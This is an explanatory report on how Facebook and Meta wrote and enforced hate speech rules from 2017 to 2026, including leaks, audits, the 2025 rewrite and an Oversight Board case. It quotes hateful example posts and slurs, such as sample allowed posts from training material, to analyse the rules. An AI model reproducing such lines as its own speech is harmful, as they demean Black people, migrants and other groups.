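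In a November 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that, depending on the type of content, review teams made the wrong call "in more than 1 out of every 10 cases" (copy in Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport, 2020). The teams were reviewing more than two million items a day, so an error rate of one in ten would have meant over 200,000 mistakes daily. His rough figure covered all kinds of content, and he said that hate speech was harder to judge than most. He attributed the vast majority of mistakes to errors in enforcing the policies rather than disagreement about what the policies should be.

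Two other studies tested Facebook by reporting posts to it. For the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2018), organisations in 27 countries sent notices to technology companies between 6 November and 15 December 2017, just before ProPublica published. Facebook received 1,408 notices and removed 79.8% of the content. For *Report and repeat* (2020), Carlson and Rousselle reported 311 items they had identified as hate speech, and Facebook removed about half. They also found inconsistent decisions on attacks and threats, and little sign that a 2018 policy update had made a difference.

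The two results may differ because of what the testers reported. The European organisations chose material they considered illegal under national law, and they sent some of it through channels reserved for trusted organisations. Neither study used a random sample, and some of the posts that stayed up may have been allowed under Facebook's rules. Both looked only for hate speech that Facebook failed to remove, so they can't show how often it deleted posts like Patton's.

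### How users got decisions reversed

Users could not appeal decisions about single posts, so those who disagreed could do little except send feedback. Of the hundreds of readers who contributed to the study, only one told ProPublica that feedback had persuaded Facebook to reverse a decision. She was Janis Ian, a Grammy-winning musician whom Facebook had banned for several days over a photo of a man with a swastika tattoo. The text on the photo urged people to speak out against a Nazi rally. Ian's fans protested, and some contacted people they knew in Silicon Valley, so even her case is poor evidence that ordinary feedback worked.

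Like Ramsey's group, other users reported the same post repeatedly in the hope of reaching a more sympathetic reviewer. Facebook said it used automation to recognise duplicate reports and limited how many times it would review a post. But if it allowed even a few reviews, repeated reports could still help. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, three reviewers would all miss it only one time in eight.

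The same tactic could get a harmless post removed. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly removing it, three reviews would raise the chance to about 27%. Mass reporting could only make deletion more likely, because users could report a post again if Facebook kept it but could not appeal if Facebook removed it. This may have happened to Mac's post after McGorry shared it with a much larger audience, though nobody has shown how many reports it received.

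Facebook was more likely to remove content when reporters asked about it than when users complained. Facebook admitted it had wrongly left up 17 posts, pages and other items, and ProPublica's list shows that it removed 16 of them after the reporters got in touch. One of the 16 was a page called "Jewish Ritual Murder". At least a dozen people had complained about it without success, as had the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, in 2012.

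## What happened to the rules afterwards?

ProPublica credited its reporting with changing a rule as well as individual decisions. In its December 2017 follow-up, it wrote that Facebook had added age to its protected characteristics in response to the June article, but it gave no date for the change and quoted nobody at Facebook about it. The subset rule remained in place, so users could still attack "poor children, beautiful women, or Indian taxi cab drivers".

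### When did Facebook add age?

Osofsky, replying for Facebook that same week, listed the traits on which the company forbade attacks and left out age. According to *Scope Creep*, The Future of Free Speech's study of hate speech rules on eight platforms, Facebook added age to its public rules in March 2020, but only for posts that paired it with another protected characteristic. It did the same for occupation in September 2020. Meta's current policy, *Hateful conduct*, includes a log of earlier versions, and the wording on age first appears partway through it.

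Facebook may have told its reviewers about age in 2017 without changing the public wording, since it still kept their instructions secret. That doesn't explain why age was still missing from the public text for almost two years after April 2018, when the company published the instructions and said that its public standards now closely mirrored them.

Facebook had meanwhile weakened the subset rule in another way. According to The Future of Free Speech, Facebook divided attacks into three tiers of severity in August 2018. The oldest versions in Meta's log apply Tier 1, the most severe, to "all subsets" of a protected group, except those described as having carried out violent crimes or sexual offences, such as abusive priests. A post comparing Black children to insects therefore broke the rules even before Facebook added age to the list. Calling them stupid was a Tier 2 attack, and the wording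 on subsets did not cover that tier. The 2020 changes closed this gap for children and narrowed it for people described by their jobs.

### Published guidelines and appeals

On 24 April 2018 Facebook published the guidelines its reviewers used and began to accept appeals about individual posts. Bickert (2018) wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that Facebook published the guidelines so that people would understand where it drew the line and experts could suggest improvements. She added that the standards themselves were not new.

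The first appeals covered posts Facebook had removed for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech or graphic violence. Bickert promised that a person would review each appeal, typically within 24 hours. Users who had reported a post that Facebook then left up still could not appeal, although she said the company was working on it. The new process would therefore have done little in most of the 49 cases from ProPublica's readers, since Facebook had left the content up in 38 of them.

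ProPublica had written about both the secrecy and the lack of appeals, but it deserves only part of the credit for these changes. Bickert did not mention a leak. She had told ProPublica before the June article that Facebook was exploring appeals for individual posts, so this work had begun before the story could influence it. BuzzFeed News' *Now You Can Read Facebook's Community Standards Playbook* called the Guardian's leak the best earlier glimpse of the guidelines. Bateyko (2018), in *Week in Review*, reported that people saw the move as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

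CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) also traced the debate to the Guardian, but it seems to have merged the two leaks, since it listed the protection of white men among the Guardian's revelations. The case for crediting ProPublica with the addition of age is stronger, because its article had made Black children the issue.

### "Men are scum"

While ProPublica was collecting its cases, Facebook's equal treatment of men and women caused a separate dispute. In autumn 2017, soon after the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment began, the writer Nicole Silverberg shared abusive comments she had received for listing ways men should do better. The comedian Marcia Belsky replied "Men are scum", and Facebook banned her for 30 days, according to van Zuylen-Wood (2019). The reviewer had probably followed the rules, since the remark was a degrading generalisation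 about a group defined only by sex.

For *Men Are Scum* (2019), Nurik interviewed 13 people in early 2018, most of them women, and argued that Facebook's moderation amounted to "gender-based censorship". She found her first interviewees through a movement that objected to such bans. Her study is useful evidence of how the women understood their punishment, but it can't establish whether Facebook punished women more often than men for similar posts.

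In slides for a policy meeting in January 2019, Facebook acknowledged accusations that it "doesn't account for social dynamics" when it removed such remarks. In a passage quoted by Hmm Daily (2019), its staff recognised that removing attacks on a gender might block speech meant to draw attention to #MeToo. The written rules nevertheless reflected Bickert's reluctance to treat men and women differently, and at the end of 2020 Facebook still counted contempt for men as hate speech.

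### The civil rights audit

Facebook also had internal evidence that Black users distrusted its enforcement. In *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) of The Washington Post described Project Vibe, a study the company finished in early 2018. An outside firm interviewed Black users in their homes in New York, Washington and Charlotte. The Post reported the study's warning that Black users were "in danger" of leaving because of how Facebook applied its hate speech policy.

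Mark Luckie, a former manager who took part, said the results looked so bad for Facebook that the company didn't want them to circulate. Facebook said it shared the analysis more broadly in 2020 and eventually followed up on many of the proposals.

In 2018 Facebook hired outside auditors, led by Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, to examine its civil rights record. The auditors published the first part of their findings, on content moderation, in 2019. They found that Facebook was removing posts in which people spoke out against discrimination, which fits the complaints of Patton and Mac. They also identified a likely cause. To protect users' privacy, Facebook did not show reviewers the comments, accompanying photos or profile picture that might have explained what a writer meant. It also did not train reviewers specifically in hate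 speech.

The *Civil Rights Audit Final Report* followed in July 2020. It covered much more than hate speech, including privacy and the 2020 census. Abril (2020), in *5 key things Facebook must improve, according to civil rights audit*, summarised the report as concluding that Facebook had failed to protect users from discrimination and hate. The auditors called Facebook's policy decisions a "tremendous setback" for civil rights.

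They had reached that conclusion without seeing some of the most relevant data. Murphy said Facebook had told her it did not record which protected groups hate speech targeted. The Washington Post later obtained internal documents containing that kind of information.

### The "worst of the worst"

The documents came from a two-year project to find out which hate speech did the most harm and whether Facebook's software was catching it. Since mid-2019, Facebook had let software delete some hate speech without sending it to a reviewer first.

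In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten posts users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected objections from company leaders known to appease right-leaning opinion, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states. These conservatives agreed about which posts were worst.

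The software was mostly catching contempt, disgust and claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men. According to an internal document from April 2020, these made up roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to takedown. The period this covers is unclear, and the figure describes only what Facebook was taking down, not all the hate speech on the site.

Other internal figures support this. In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and Jews. During the June 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms that the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

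The researchers found several causes:

- The rules were race-blind, so the software did not distinguish between targets.
- It was better at finding common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" than rarer and more harmful ones.
- Facebook had decided not to let it delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't easily tell when members of a group were using a slur among themselves.

The last decision made sense for each slur on its own, but it left minorities exposed to the words meant to hurt them most while the software kept deleting insults to white people.

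In December 2019 the team was ready to propose that software should automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else to a reviewer. The team hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

In February 2020, Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes. People familiar with the discussion told the Post that the executives thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hate towards transgender people as an expression of opinion.

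Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. According to the Post, the software would have continued to protect five groups. Women were not one of them, so Stone's first example is a fair objection, although a violent comment about women was among the ten worst posts. His second example doesn't fit the Post's account, because people of mixed race were one of the five groups.

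The leaders did approve a narrower change, which engineers announced internally in October 2020. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that this led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. That is about 70,000 a week, more than the weekly total Facebook gave for hate speech deletions in mid-2017. The comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them.

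These findings are about race-blind software, not the subset rule, and the Post gave no figures for attacks on groups such as Black children or female drivers.

The project therefore largely supports Danielle Citron's objection to colour-blind rules. Citron reviewed the documents for the newspaper and said that "overly blunt" algorithms were filtering out conversations about racism. But the 2020 change did not settle how to rank groups across the world. The Future of Free Speech pointed out, for example, that Muslims are a majority in more than 40 countries.

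### The 2025 rewrite

On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened the written rules and renamed the policy "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, noted that Meta had dropped the statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Schneider also wrote that Meta had removed every mention of offline violence, but the current policy still uses that phrase in its definition of harmful stereotypes.

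According to the log, Meta removed expressions of hate and dismissal, such as "I hate" and "I don't like", from the list of attacks. It also began allowing users to call people mentally ill on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate.

Two days later, The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) reported on training material that marked sample posts "Allow" or "Remove". Reviewers were to allow "I'm a proud racist" and "Black people are more violent than Whites". They were to remove a claim that white people were more intelligent than Black people, unless the user offered some support for it.

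Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The training material allowed "Japanese are all Yakuza", which calls a whole nationality gangsters, but not "Black people are all drug dealers". Meta also got an example wrong, as Stone said after the article appeared that a post using a slur for transgender people about a 17-year-old girl should have been an example of what to remove. Reviewers were likely to make the same mistake if the people writing the training material could make it.

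Kaplan, by then Meta's global policy chief, said the company was removing restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst.

Kate Klonick, who had warned ProPublica in 2017 about powerful people's influence over the rules and was now a law professor at St. John's University, called the claim that the new rules were more neutral "a farce and a lie". She saw the changes as pandering to one party. The evidence mostly supports her. The special permission to allege mental illness applied to gender and sexual orientation but not to race or religion, and Zuckerberg's remark about elections makes it hard to call the timing apolitical.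 Some of the new freedom did apply to everyone, since users could also write "I don't care for white people".

The leak also showed that adding a trait could still reduce a group's protection. Reviewers were to remove "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" but allow "Mexican immigrants are trash!" Calling people dirty and calling them worthless both belong in Tier 2, and national origin is a protected characteristic, so an insult to Mexicans should be treated the same as one to Hispanics. The second insult was allowed because it was aimed at immigrants, whom Meta protects only from Tier 1 attacks. In 2017, adding the word "children" to an attack on Black people had likewise made it permissible.

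The rewrite also ended the old distinction between calling migrants "filthy" and calling them "filth", and users can now write both. Meta moved comparisons to filth from Tier 1 to the milder category of insults, from which migrants have no protection.

### Enforcement in 2026

In autumn 2026 the January 2025 rewrite was still the newest change in Meta's log. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Meta had also moved away from looking for hateful content itself and now relied more on users' reports. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. An increase of that size is worrying, but it could come from the looser rules, less active enforcement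 or a change in what people were posting.

Automated systems decide which user reports to send to reviewers, so a report may not reach a person. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a decision of 17 September 2026, concerned an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Two people, including the councillor, reported the video for bullying and appealed when Meta left it up. No human reviewed the reports or the appeals. Bickert's 2018 promise had covered only appeals against removals, so someone who wanted a post taken down could still complete the whole process without reaching a person.

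Meta argued that the video accused only some refugees. Most of the Oversight Board thought it accused refugees as a whole and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views and was not hate speech.

The argument over "some" matters because Meta later replaced "all subsets" with a rule that excludes groups "representing less than half of a group" from Tier 1. Read literally, this rule could exclude Black children, who are fewer than half of Black people in the United States. They would then be protected from insults but not from comparisons to animals, which Meta can hardly have intended. A better reading is that the exception is for phrases such as "some refugees", and that Black children are a protected group of their own because age now counts alongside race. Meta doesn't explain in its policy which reading is right.

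### The 2017 cases under the current policy

The first three rows of this table use a hypothetical Tier 2 insult, such as calling the group stupid. The other rows use the posts and the slide from 2017.

| Target | Result in 2017 | Relevant rule now | Likely result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Delete | Race and sex are protected | Delete |
| Black children | Leave up | Age counts beside race | Delete |
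| Female drivers | Leave up | Traits "such as occupation" get "some protections" beside sex | Unclear, because Meta doesn't specify the protections |
| "Radicalized" Muslims (Higgins's post) | Leave up | Tier 1 excludes groups described as violent criminals or "representing less than half of a group" | Probably allowed under this policy, but the call to kill could break Meta's separate rules on violence |
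| White people (Delgado's post) | Delete | Race is protected, and Tier 2 covers insults about character | Unclear, because Meta's examples of such insults don't include racism |
| Migrants ("lazy and filthy") | Leave up | Migrants have protection only from Tier 1 attacks | Leave up |
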